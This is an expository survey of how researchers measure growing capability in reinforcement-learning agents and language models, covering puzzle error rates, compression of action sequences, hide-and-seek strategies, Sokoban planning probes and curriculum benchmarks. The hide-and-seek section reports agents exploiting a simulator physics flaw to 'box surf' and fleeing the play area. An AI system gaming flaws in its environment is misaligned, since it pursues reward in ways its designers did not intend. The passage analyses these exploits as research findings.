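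The larger problem is easy because the boat holds two pairs. One pair can act as the crew, take another pair across, return and repeat. No actor is separated from their agent, and the solution takes 197 crossings. This method is impossible with a three-person boat, so the solver has to split pairs and reunite them in the right order. If progress were graphed by the length of solved problems, the repetitive solution would count for more than the difficult one.

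### What makes a long Hanoi solution fail

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 255-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle was harder per move than the 31-move puzzle, even though the rule for choosing a move was the same. If the model solved the 31-move puzzle 95% of the time, the same error rate per move would let it solve the 255-move puzzle 66% of the time, but it almost never did. Conversely, an error rate high enough to cause a first mistake around move 40 would let it solve the 31-move puzzle only about half the time. The model may have had more trouble keeping track of eight disks than five.

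Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving models the Hanoi algorithm did not improve their results. They took this as further evidence of weak reasoning, but the result also fits the opposite view, that the models already knew what to do and failed to carry it out.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone, using a task that required no planning. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its attempts by turn 15.

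The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text also contributed. The formula with constant p is therefore too simple for these models, in which one mistake can make later ones more likely.

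Reasoning models did not become more error-prone after earlier mistakes, and they could execute much longer tasks. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If these are the lengths that each model completes half the time, GPT-5 makes about one mistake in 3,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 620. Sinha and colleagues show convincingly that models can fail at a long task even when every step is easy and the plan is supplied. Execution errors are therefore a plausible explanation for the Hanoi failures, but the models in this study were adding numbers, and they could fail at Hanoi for different reasons.

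*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this more closely by keeping the number of disks at ten and varying only how many moves the model had to list. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution would not help, and the prompt gave a rule for finding the disk to move. Accuracy declined in the way the paper's model of small accumulating errors predicted. This design is better than adding disks because the solution gets longer while the puzzle stays the same size. The good fit makes a sudden failure of reasoning a less likely explanation, though it does not rule out every alternative.

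If accumulating errors are the problem, correcting them at each step should allow much longer solutions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for Tower of Hanoi. It split the task into single moves, each handled by a separate call to a language model. For each move, the system discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable and kept sampling until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. It completed more than a million moves without a mistake, enough to solve the puzzle with 20 disks.

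A simplified calculation shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, there is only one possible wrong answer, and the votes are independent. The chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

With p = 0.99, a single answer per move would give a 50% chance of completing 69 moves. Requiring a lead of three votes on each move gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks, and a lead of four gives 99%. Voting makes the system much more reliable, but the model inside it has not learned anything new, so the length of the solution is a poor measure of the model's sophistication.

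The question still applies to newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles and models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and attributes collapse on Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound until the model loses track of the state. Later models may solve the puzzle with more disks, but a higher limit alone would not show whether they make fewer errors, keep track of more disks or plan better.

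To find out whether a larger puzzle is harder or only longer, a researcher can vary the number of moves and the number of disks separately. In one test, the model makes more moves with the same number of disks. In the other, it makes a single move from positions with different numbers of disks. *LEAD* (2026) uses prompts of this second kind, which give the model an intermediate position and instruct it not to solve the whole puzzle. The larger puzzle is only longer if accuracy on single moves stays the same as disks are added. If accuracy falls, the individual moves have also become harder for that model.

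## Measuring the behaviour itself

To find out whether an agent's behaviour has become more complex, a researcher can save its actions as a sequence and measure how well the sequence compresses. This captures what the agent did, whereas path lengths, wall counts and disk counts describe the task, and success rates show only whether the agent completed it.

### Compressing a sequence of actions

LZ78, a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1978, splits a sequence of actions into phrases. It reads until it has a stretch that matches no earlier phrase, stores that stretch as a new phrase, and continues from the next action. Each new phrase is therefore either a single action or an earlier phrase plus one action, so the compressed version stores only the earlier phrase's number and the added action.

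With F for a step forward, and L and R for turns, twelve forward moves split into F, FF, FFF, FFFF and FF. The sequence ends before the last phrase can grow into a new one, so the total is five. The sequence FRLLFRRFLFLR also has twelve actions, but it splits into seven phrases:

| Phrase | Actions | Built from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | new action |
| 2 | R | new action |
| 3 | L | new action |
| 4 | LF | phrase 3 and F |
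| 5 | RR | phrase 2 and R |
| 6 | FL | phrase 1 and L |
| 7 | FLR | phrase 6 and R |

In a simple binary code, the five phrases take 16 bits and the seven take 28. Uncompressed, twelve actions at two bits each take 24 bits, so compression makes the irregular sequence longer. The difference between regular and irregular sequences grows with length. A full episode of 250 forward moves gives 22 phrases, while 250 actions chosen at random from the same three give a little over 70 on average. The wall-follower's 28 actions in the opening maze are mostly long straights and give only eight phrases.

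The compressed size is an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a sequence and then stops. No algorithm can compute this length for every sequence, but compression gives an upper limit, because the compressed file and the decompression program together form a program that prints the sequence. The true value can be much lower. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015), in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, give the example of the digits of π, which a compressor treats as random even though a short program can produce them.

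Compressors also work badly on short sequences. In *Generating behavioral acts of predetermined apparent complexity*, Olifer (2017) used the common compressor gzip on 1,024 random bytes and got 1,053 bytes. A file of 1,024 zero bytes compressed to 35 bytes, most of it overhead. Zenil and colleagues analysed routes of two to six turns that scout ants reportedly passed on to other ants. Another compressor, bzip2, gave 37 to 39 bytes for every route, and these sizes did not correlate with the time the ants took to pass the route on. A method designed for short sequences, which estimates complexity from how often small random programs produce a sequence, gave a correlation of 0.82 with that time.

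Zenil and colleagues consider compressors unsuitable for strings shorter than a few hundred symbols. Many successful maze episodes are much shorter than that, so it is better to join a checkpoint's episodes into one long file before compressing them.

### Why the compressed size falls

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues tracked the compressed size of their maze agents' actions using LZW, a variant of LZ78. The compressed size fell for every method as the agents became "more decisive", even though PAIRED's levels were growing. Solved path length, the other proposed measure of behavioural complexity, would rise as agents completed longer levels, so the two measures can move in opposite directions during the same training run.

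The fall under domain randomisation must come from the agent, because the levels there did not change on average, but it may have causes other than better navigation. An untrained agent often wanders until the time limit of 250 steps, while a trained one may finish in 30, so its sequence takes less space even if it is just as irregular. The agent may also have stopped using the four actions that are useless in a maze. Recording a random choice takes 2.8 bits with all seven actions and 1.6 bits with the other three, so this alone would reduce the size by 44%. To remove both effects, a researcher can leave out the useless actions and divide the sequence's size by its length.

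Good behaviour is often repetitive. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-legged walker whose actions became more compressible as it learned, partly because it was trained to prefer simple action sequences. On eight simulated movement tasks, agents that received extra reward for compressible actions usually learned faster than agents trained with the standard algorithm, and never did clearly worse. Walking and running repeat the same leg movements, so a preference for repetition directs the search towards good solutions. But the preference can be too strong. A second version, which rewarded actions that a neural network could predict, earned only about three quarters as much reward as the first on the hopping, running and walking tasks.

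Random behaviour scores highest because there are too few short descriptions to cover every sequence. Fewer than one in a thousand binary sequences of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, whatever the method, so a random sequence almost certainly has no pattern that would shorten it much. An untrained agent therefore starts near the maximum, and almost any habit lowers its score, whether it is following walls to the goal or walking into the same wall until time runs out.

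A rise is equally hard to interpret. The agent may have learned a more varied strategy, its choices may have become more random, or the generator may have started to build corridors with irregular bends. Neither a rise nor a fall is evidence of sophistication by itself. The measure is more useful when it is computed on a fixed set of levels, reported with success rates, and compared with a baseline of the same actions in shuffled order. If the real order compresses much better than the shuffled one, the agent's actions follow a pattern over time, beyond favouring some actions over others.

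### Separating structure from noise

Theorists have proposed several quantities that are low for both constant and random sequences, and high only for sequences with a lot of structure. Three are especially relevant here:

- Logical depth, which Charles Bennett defined in 1988, is the time it takes to run the shortest program for a sequence, or the fastest of the programs that are nearly as short. A random sequence needs a long program, but that program only copies out a list, so it finishes quickly. A deep sequence has a short program that needs a lot of computation, as may be true of the moves that solve a hard puzzle.
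- Algorithmic sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1987, divides the description of a sequence into a general rule and the details that pick out this sequence from all those that fit the rule. It is the length of the shortest rule for which the two parts together are about as short as the best possible description. For a random sequence, the rule is only "any sequence of this length". (Despite its name, this is a property of a sequence and does not measure which problems an agent can solve.)
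- Effective complexity, which Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in the 1990s, is the length of a compact description of something's regularities, leaving out whatever is incidental.

Olifer illustrates the split between rule and details with two kinds of 1,024-byte file, each standing for a kind of behaviour. In one, half the bits are random. In the other, the pattern in the first byte repeats in a fixed cycle. Ordinary compression reduces the half-random files to an average of 4,159 bits and the cyclic files to 347. Olifer then subtracts the bits needed to specify one file among all the allowed variants, which is 4,096 for the half-random files and 4 for the cyclic ones. This leaves 63 bits of structure for the half-random files and 343 for the cyclic ones, which reverses the ranking.

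The reversal is less impressive than it looks because most of the 343 bits are gzip's overhead. A file of zeros would score about 280 bits by the same method. The calculation also required knowing how many variants there were, which Olifer knew only from having made the files. For a trained agent, nobody knows how many action sequences would count as the same behaviour.

All three quantities are hard to compute for an agent because they depend on finding the shortest description, or one close to it, and no algorithm can do that in general. The agent's own network is a program that produces its actions, but it has so many weights that it is probably far from the shortest. Effective complexity also requires someone to decide which regularities matter.

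Researchers can still use rough estimates. Zenil and colleagues estimated Kolmogorov complexity and logical depth for rats that chose between two holes and got a reward when a computer program failed to predict their choice. The rats beat the weakest of three programs by settling on simple repeating patterns. Their choices against the strongest program, which they could not beat, had high Kolmogorov complexity but less depth than their choices against the middle one. This fits the original experimenters' conclusion that the rats had switched to choosing at random. But choosing at random is a sensible defence against an opponent that looks for patterns, so low depth does not necessarily mean poor play.

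Even a perfect calculation of depth would leave out how the agent arrived at its actions. An agent that has memorised the solution to a puzzle and one that works it out make the same moves, so their behaviour has the same depth.

A more practical approach is to summarise the policy as rules and check whether the rules change. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use a program that searches for logical rules matching what the agent did in recorded situations, then compare the wording and meaning of the rules from different points in training. This can reveal a change of strategy between two checkpoints with the same return. In the maze with a locked door, for example, a new rule for using the key would be much better evidence of a new ability than a change in compressed size. But the rules can use only the terms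 the researcher supplies, so if those terms don't include keys, this rule cannot appear even if the agent uses keys well.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

The best-known account of behaviour becoming more complex during training is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which two teams of one to three agents learned to play hide-and-seek against each other in a simulated physical world. The world contained three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects, and lock them in place so that the other team could not move them.

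An episode lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of it, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider earned 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. There was also a penalty for leaving the play area, but no other reward, not even for touching a box or a ramp.

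The agents went through six strategies, each a response to the one before:

| Strategy | Episodes before it appeared | Change in the use of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training | None needed |
| Hiders build a fort from boxes and lock it | About 25 million | Hiders move and lock boxes much more during preparation |
| Seekers use a ramp to jump into the fort | About 100 million | Ramps move more after preparation |
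| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million | Hiders move and lock ramps during preparation |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | About 380 million | Boxes move slightly more after preparation |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later than 380 million | Hiders lock more boxes during preparation |

The episode counts are approximate. In the paper's tests of training scale, the standard setup took 132 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach the fourth strategy.

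Baker and colleagues tracked these changes by recording the furthest that any box or ramp moved and how many objects of each type were locked, with separate figures for the preparation phase. The curves, which come from three training runs, are good evidence that the agents changed what they did with objects. Videos and traces of individual games show what purpose the changes served.

The number of strategies also depended on the environment. With no walls, teams of one to three agents went through only four stages, and teams of one went through only two. Agents trained with much smaller batches of experience did not reach the fourth stage. A count of strategies therefore depends on the game and the amount of training, and comparing counts from different environments as if they measured the agents alone would be misleading.

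### Rewards, ratings and object counts

Baker and colleagues wanted a quantitative measure of progress as well, and found problems with the three obvious candidates.

**Reward.** In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, so reward stays flat if both teams improve equally, just as it would if neither had learned anything. Reward can also fall despite a team's progress. The hiders' reward kept falling after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do it.

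**Ratings.** The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 0.76. After each game, the player's rating changes by a constant multiplied by the difference between the actual and the expected score. TrueSkill, a later system, also keeps track of how uncertain each rating is and can handle teams.

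A researcher can rate saved checkpoints by making them play one another, which solves the main problem with reward. If late seekers find early hiders easily, they have improved, even if their reward against current hiders is flat. But a rating doesn't show how they improved. Seekers that get better at chasing and seekers that learn to use ramps may both gain 200 points, and even a 2,000-point gain could come entirely from better chasing. Solved path length also doesn't show how an agent improved.

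A single number also cannot represent strategies that beat one another in a circle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the three get the same rating even though they may play quite differently.

**Object statistics.** The distance a ramp moves does not show where it went. A seeker dragging a ramp to a fort and a hider dragging it away from one may move it equally far. Measuring the preparation phase separately helps here, but only because the researchers already knew about both strategies. Baker and colleagues expect such measures to become difficult and costly to design as environments grow.

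They also trained agents with no opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations the agents had rarely encountered. When the reward depended only on where the boxes were, these agents moved boxes a great deal, even though they had no one to hide from and no reason to build a fort. A large amount of box movement is therefore not enough to show that an agent uses boxes as tools.

### Five transfer tests

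Baker and colleagues therefore proposed testing the agents on other tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared agents trained in hide-and-seek with new agents and with the agents rewarded for exploration. In four of the tests, they trained all three kinds of agent further. In the counting test, they kept the network fixed and trained only a small added classifier, which took the agent's memory as input.

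| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents | Results from the first strategy to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration agents | Very good at the first stage, worse later |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both | Improved at every stage, by 20% overall |
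| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both | Improved |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both | No clear relation |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as new agents, but slightly slower to learn | No clear relation |

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the five tests. Most surprisingly, the hiders learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than agents with no training, even though they had practised building forts for hundreds of millions of episodes.

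The comparison between stages is stronger evidence against the idea that the six strategies reflect growing skill with objects. On the two construction tests, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from the later stages. The improvement on lock and return does suggest that the agents' memory got better. A researcher who judged progress only by the sequence of strategies would naturally have concluded that skill in handling objects had grown most.

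The agents may have skills that further training doesn't reveal, because it measures how useful a network is as a starting point. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were entangled, so training could not easily extract the part needed for a new task. For example, a hider may be able to build a fort around itself when seekers are about to arrive, but have no separate ability to surround a cylinder. Some of what the agents learned did carry over to small changes in the game. When the researchers added a third or fourth ramp without further training, the hiders' reward fell only gradually.

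The agents became more sophisticated at hide-and-seek, because each new strategy solved a problem the team's earlier strategies could not. The evidence that they became better at using tools in general is weak.

### Does box surfing count?

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth strategy to be the last, since the hiders had locked away the only objects that could get a seeker over a wall. The seekers then brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box, and rode it to the fort. This "box surfing" works because the simulator, unlike real physics, lets agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent can move the box it is standing on by holding it.

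There is a strong case for counting the new strategy as sophisticated. It overcame the locked ramps that had defeated the earlier strategy, and it needs several steps in the right order, the first few of which bring no reward by themselves. The seekers learned how their world worked and used that knowledge, and their training gave them no way to learn that this part of the world was a mistake.

The argument against counting box surfing is that it depends on a flaw in the simulation. Baker and colleagues list it among the agents' exploits, along with hiders that ran out of the play area while shielding themselves with boxes. They also present hide-and-seek as a way to produce skills relevant to humans, and riding a box by pushing on it from above is not one. Box surfing and the last of the six strategies, which is a defence against it, exist only because of this flaw.

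It seems best to count box surfing as sophistication in this simulator, but to leave it out of any claim about physical skills. An exploit that let a seeker win by walking through a wall would deserve less credit, because it would need no strategy. To test whether box surfing taught the seekers anything more general, researchers could correct the simulator and continue training seekers from the fourth and fifth stages. If the box surfers found another way into the fort sooner than the others, they had probably learned something useful about combining objects; otherwise, they had learned only how to box surf.

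### Treating the agent like an animal

More recent work has looked for planning, which is a good candidate for a new kind of ability. An agent that plans considers possible future actions and their likely results before it acts, so it can handle problems that an agent with fixed habits can't.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, borrowed methods from the study of animal behaviour. Their agents forage in ForageWorld, a 96 by 96 grid, and see only 9 by 11 cells at a time. They have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Eating depletes the food in an area, so they have to move on and come back later. The agents' networks have a memory but no built-in map or planning procedure.

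Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near their starting point. After about 20,000 training iterations, they abruptly began to travel further, balance food against water more carefully and make tools much more often. Reward curves only partly showed these changes. Survival time, the closest thing to a length measure in this environment, could have increased because the agents got better at staying put, but the records of travel and tool use show that they were behaving differently.

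Simmons-Edler and colleagues also tested what influenced an agent's choice of feeding place. They fitted a statistical model to its decisions 50 steps before it ate. Agents preferred places they had visited more recently and where they had eaten less, met fewer predators and seen more cows. All of this information was from the past and usually out of sight, so the agents must have used memory. A count of steps survived or distance travelled would not show this use of memory.

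The evidence for planning is weaker. A simple decoder could use the state of an agent's network to predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance. But regular habits also make an agent predictable. These agents often returned to their starting point, for example, and a decoder could use that pattern whether or not they had considered any alternative.

In the main decoding experiments, the agents had a second training objective, which was to report their current position relative to the start. Without it, decoding fell to chance and the agents did worse in large arenas. The second objective helped them keep track of where they were, but the result does not show that ordinary reward alone would lead agents to represent their future routes.

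### Reading plans from Sokoban agents

The evidence is much stronger for Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, because researchers have found and changed plans inside the agents' networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) requires a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

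One study examined an agent that pushes boxes around a board. Its network has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square, and runs three rounds of computation before each move. The agent had no built-in model of the game or search procedure. To look for plans, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the numbers for one square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent itself would next step onto the square.

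A probe might succeed by working out the solution from the positions of the boxes, even if the agent had planned nothing. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board alone, and it did far worse. The agent's memory contained information about its future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board.

The decoded moves usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked, which suggests that the agent was evaluating its plans. Bush and colleagues then steered the agent's behaviour by altering the plans inside the network. This step, which the ForageWorld study lacks, makes the evidence of planning much more convincing, because a probe can find information that the agent never uses.

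Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a similar agent, trained on 10 by 10 boards, and could read its plans without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, a high number on a square generally meant that a box or the agent would leave that square in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the 59, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

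They also worked out much of how the plans form. The network starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, a simple form of backtracking that lets another route take over. The main analysis covers one network, but the researchers found the same structures in four others they trained separately.

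An experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues shows that an agent can solve larger tasks without becoming more sophisticated. They multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which let the agent solve a 40 by 40 level, sixteen times the area of the boards it had trained on. The change helped the network hold longer routes in memory, but the agent had learned nothing new. A researcher who knew only the size of the largest solved level could have mistaken this for a large gain in ability.

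Conversely, an agent could switch from habits to planning while the length of the levels it solves stays the same, and the change would be visible only inside the network. Bush and colleagues found that plans appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. This benefit is easier to test for than the plans because it does not require interpreting the network. In earlier work on this type of agent, showing it the first position ten times before it moved raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. A researcher can give every checkpoint the same extra time on the same levels and see when it starts to help.

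Extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so the probes and interventions are still needed to confirm planning. They are harder to use outside Sokoban. The Sokoban networks see the whole board from the start and store information about each square in the matching part of their memory, so researchers know where to look. The maze agents see only a small patch at a time, and their memory has no such layout. If a maze agent only follows walls, a probe should find little information about turns beyond the cells it has seen, even if the agent can solve long mazes.

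## Testing whether later agents can do what earlier ones could not

To show that training gave an agent a new ability, a researcher needs levels that the later agent solves and earlier agents fail. Evidence of planning inside the network only describes how the agent works. Levels saved during training give the weakest evidence, because the later agent may have practised on them. Counting the challenges that every earlier agent failed is a stricter test, and testing on levels that no agent trained on is stricter still.

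### Running every checkpoint on the levels of every stage

In cross-evaluation, the researcher saves levels from several stages of training and runs every checkpoint on all of them. Even two checkpoints and two stages can distinguish three outcomes, as these invented success rates show:

| Outcome | Early checkpoint: early levels | Early checkpoint: late levels | Late checkpoint: early levels | Late checkpoint: late levels |
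|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting progress | 90% | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Forgetting | 90% | 5% | 20% | 85% |
| New levels, same ability | 90% | 85% | 90% | 85% |

A complexity curve could rise in all three cases. In the third, the generator has only moved on to levels the early agent could already solve.

An agent that seems to have specialised in late levels may only have memorised their layouts. The researcher can test this by making new levels of the same kind and seeing whether the agent's success rate drops. An agent that memorised layouts should fail many of the new levels, whereas one that has only forgotten the early levels should still do well.

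*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* includes a small cross-evaluation of ACCEL checkpoints from 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 updates. The researchers followed one maze through generations of edits and tested the agents on generations 27, 45, 53 and 63. All four checkpoints could solve the maze at generation 27, but only the two latest got a high return at generation 63. The wider test described earlier, which plotted success rates against block count and path length, gave a similar result.

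This is the pattern of lasting progress, although the late agent may have practised on many of these levels. Testing it on new edits of the same levels, kept out of ACCEL's store, would show how much that practice helped. The choice of levels also makes forgetting hard to detect. The researchers started from levels in the final store and traced their ancestors, so the test would omit any kind of level that had no descendants in that store, even if the agent could no longer solve it.

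POET trains a separate agent for each obstacle course. *Enhanced POET* tested the agents from the first 80 courses of a run on all 80. Every agent solved its own course, but most did poorly on courses created much later, and agents also had limited success on courses older than their own. The paper describes the agents as specialists, because the later ones had new abilities but often lacked those of the earlier ones.

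Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) repeated this kind of test in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* and found more general ability. They modified Enhanced POET so that the agents' networks could grow during training. Late agents did much better than early ones across 80 courses from their own run. On 60 courses built by rival methods, the best version solved 90%. This second test is more convincing because the agents had not trained on those courses, but each method was run only twice, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

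Cross-evaluation can also show whether a weak agent has lost an ability or never had it. Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED's racing agents could "no longer" drive the simpler original tracks, which suggests forgetting. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that fell behind its partner early and never recovered. After five million steps, it still could not drive simple round tracks that its partner found easy. Some earlier checkpoint should be able to drive these tracks if the agent forgot how, but none should if it never learned.

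### Counting challenges that defeat every earlier agent

Enhanced POET replaces the choice of a few checkpoints with a running count called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When the algorithm creates it, it is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against all the agents from the run so far, including archived ones.
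- An agent in the same run eventually solves it.

The first condition excludes challenges that past agents already mastered, and the second excludes impossible ones. A walking agent has solved a course if it reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

The original POET accepted courses with returns between 50 and 300, rejecting those above 300 as too easy. A course could therefore count as a new challenge even though an archived agent had already solved it with a score of 250. Using the solving score as the upper limit would exclude such courses.

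The comparison of agents' rankings described earlier serves as a separate measure of novelty and determines which acceptable courses enter the run. A new course's novelty score is its average distance from the five most similar courses. On the original terrain, this measure needed about 82% more computation than the hand-designed one to produce the same diversity and difficulty, but it also works for terrain that has no list of obstacle settings to compare.

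Enhanced POET generates its terrain with a small neural network that takes each horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The first networks produce flat or sloping ground, and mutations that add nodes and connections make more intricate shapes possible.

The researchers ran each system five times and plotted the median count. The original POET's count at first rose about as fast as Enhanced POET's, but it levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. *Enhanced POET* attributes the original's plateau to its small set of obstacle types, which left few new courses to create. Enhanced POET's count slowed because harder courses took longer to learn, so agents took longer to qualify for producing new ones.

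This is good evidence that the enhanced system could keep producing challenges for much longer, but weaker evidence about the agents, because the comparison changed both the algorithm and the terrain. The original agents might have continued to improve in richer terrain.

The agent's network can also limit the count. Nasir and colleagues found that with networks of fixed size, Enhanced POET's count grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations, while their best version with growing networks continued at a steady rate. They attribute the slowdown to the fixed networks' limited capacity. However, the version with the highest count also used the most computation. A plot of ANNECS against iterations does not show this difference in computation, so plotting the count against computation as well would be useful.

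### Could simpler training solve the same courses?

A high count would be less impressive if an ordinary learning algorithm could solve the late courses directly. The Enhanced POET paper tested this with 15 target courses, three from each of five runs. Each run supplied one course solved in the first 10% of its sequence, one from the middle and one from the last 10%. In each case, the target was the course with the lowest initial score.

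The experiment had two kinds of control. One trained a new agent directly on the target. The other used a hand-made curriculum that began on flat ground and raised the terrain towards its full height in steps of 2%, taking the next step whenever the agent scored well enough. Each control used two learning algorithms, POET's own and PPO, with five attempts per target, for 300 runs in total.

The controls could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. PPO solved some middle courses, but direct training solved none of the late ones, and the hand-made curriculum also fell well short there. The same learning algorithm that failed alone succeeded inside POET, so the order of training and the transfer of agents between courses must have helped.

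This comparison favours POET in two ways. First, all 15 targets were courses that POET had already solved, so its perfect score was guaranteed. A fairer test would also include courses that POET had created but failed to solve, to see whether the controls could solve any. Second, the computing budget included POET's training on the target and its direct ancestors, and the computation used for attempted transfers into them, but apparently not the training that transferred agents had received on other branches.

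Neither problem seems large enough to explain such a consistent failure on late courses. The controls show convincingly that these courses were hard to learn from scratch, even when the difficulty increased smoothly, but not that POET's agents had accumulated many skills. The grid of 80 agents suggests that most had not.

### How the count can mislead

ANNECS can rise through variety alone. Suppose every maze has ten junctions, and an arrow on the floor at each one shows whether to turn left or right. The agent earns a small reward for every junction it passes, and a wrong turn ends the attempt. There are 2^10, or 1,024, such mazes.

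In one system, the agents ignore the arrows and memorise a sequence of turns. An agent trained on one maze gets partway through a similar one, then fails where the routes differ. The new maze is therefore neither too easy nor too hard, and a copy of the agent can learn it. The system can repeat this until it has counted all 1,024 mazes, although each agent can solve only one. The novelty measure would not prevent this, because agents with different memorised routes do best on different mazes.

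In another system, an agent learns to follow the arrows. After solving its first maze, it can solve all the others without further training. None of the others counts as a new challenge, so ANNECS stops at one, which is lower than the count for the less capable agent.

This makes ANNECS better suited to its original purpose of measuring whether a system keeps producing challenges it can later solve. A researcher making a claim about an agent's ability should also report how many of the counted environments the best single agent can solve. In this example, that number is one for the system that memorises and 1,024 for the system that follows arrows. When ANNECS levels off, the number also helps researchers tell whether the agents have stopped learning or have become too general for the generator to challenge.

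### Unseen mazes

A held-out test avoids the main weakness of both methods because no agent has trained on its levels. In 2020, Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on several mazes that the generators had not produced. Agents from every training method did well in simple rooms with scattered blocks, but their results differed on hand-designed mazes with long routes. PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts on a maze called Labyrinth and 18% on one called Maze. Minimax agents succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels failed every time.

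These results showed that PAIRED's agents could navigate mazes of a kind they had not practised on. But each percentage comes from only ten attempts by each of five agents. Repeated attempts by one agent on a fixed maze may all go the same way, so 40% could mean that every agent succeeded in about four of its ten attempts, or that two agents always succeeded and three never did. These possibilities support different claims about how reliably the method trains a capable agent.

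The comparison changed when Jiang and colleagues gave every method 25 blocks. They trained ten agents with each method for 250 million steps and gave each agent 100 attempts on every test maze. PAIRED's agents had practised on longer mazes but, as noted earlier, had only half the average return of agents trained on random levels. The results for each maze show where they fell behind:

| Unseen maze | Random generation | PAIRED | Improved PLR |
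|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Maze2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| SixteenRooms | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

(These are returns, which also reward speed, so they are not directly comparable with the 2020 success rates.)

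PAIRED's deficit came from the last four mazes. On the first four it did about as well as random generation, and its small leads there mean little because most of the standard errors were around 0.1. Practice on longer mazes gave no clear advantage even in the labyrinths, where it might have been expected to help most. PAIRED's agents did much worse in corridors and rooms, where agents trained on random levels often succeeded.

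In 2022, the ACCEL researchers compared success rates on twelve mazes. They had used three of these to choose settings, so the last column leaves those three out:

| Method | Average on 12 mazes | Average on the other 9 |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| PLR | 0.71 | 0.72 |
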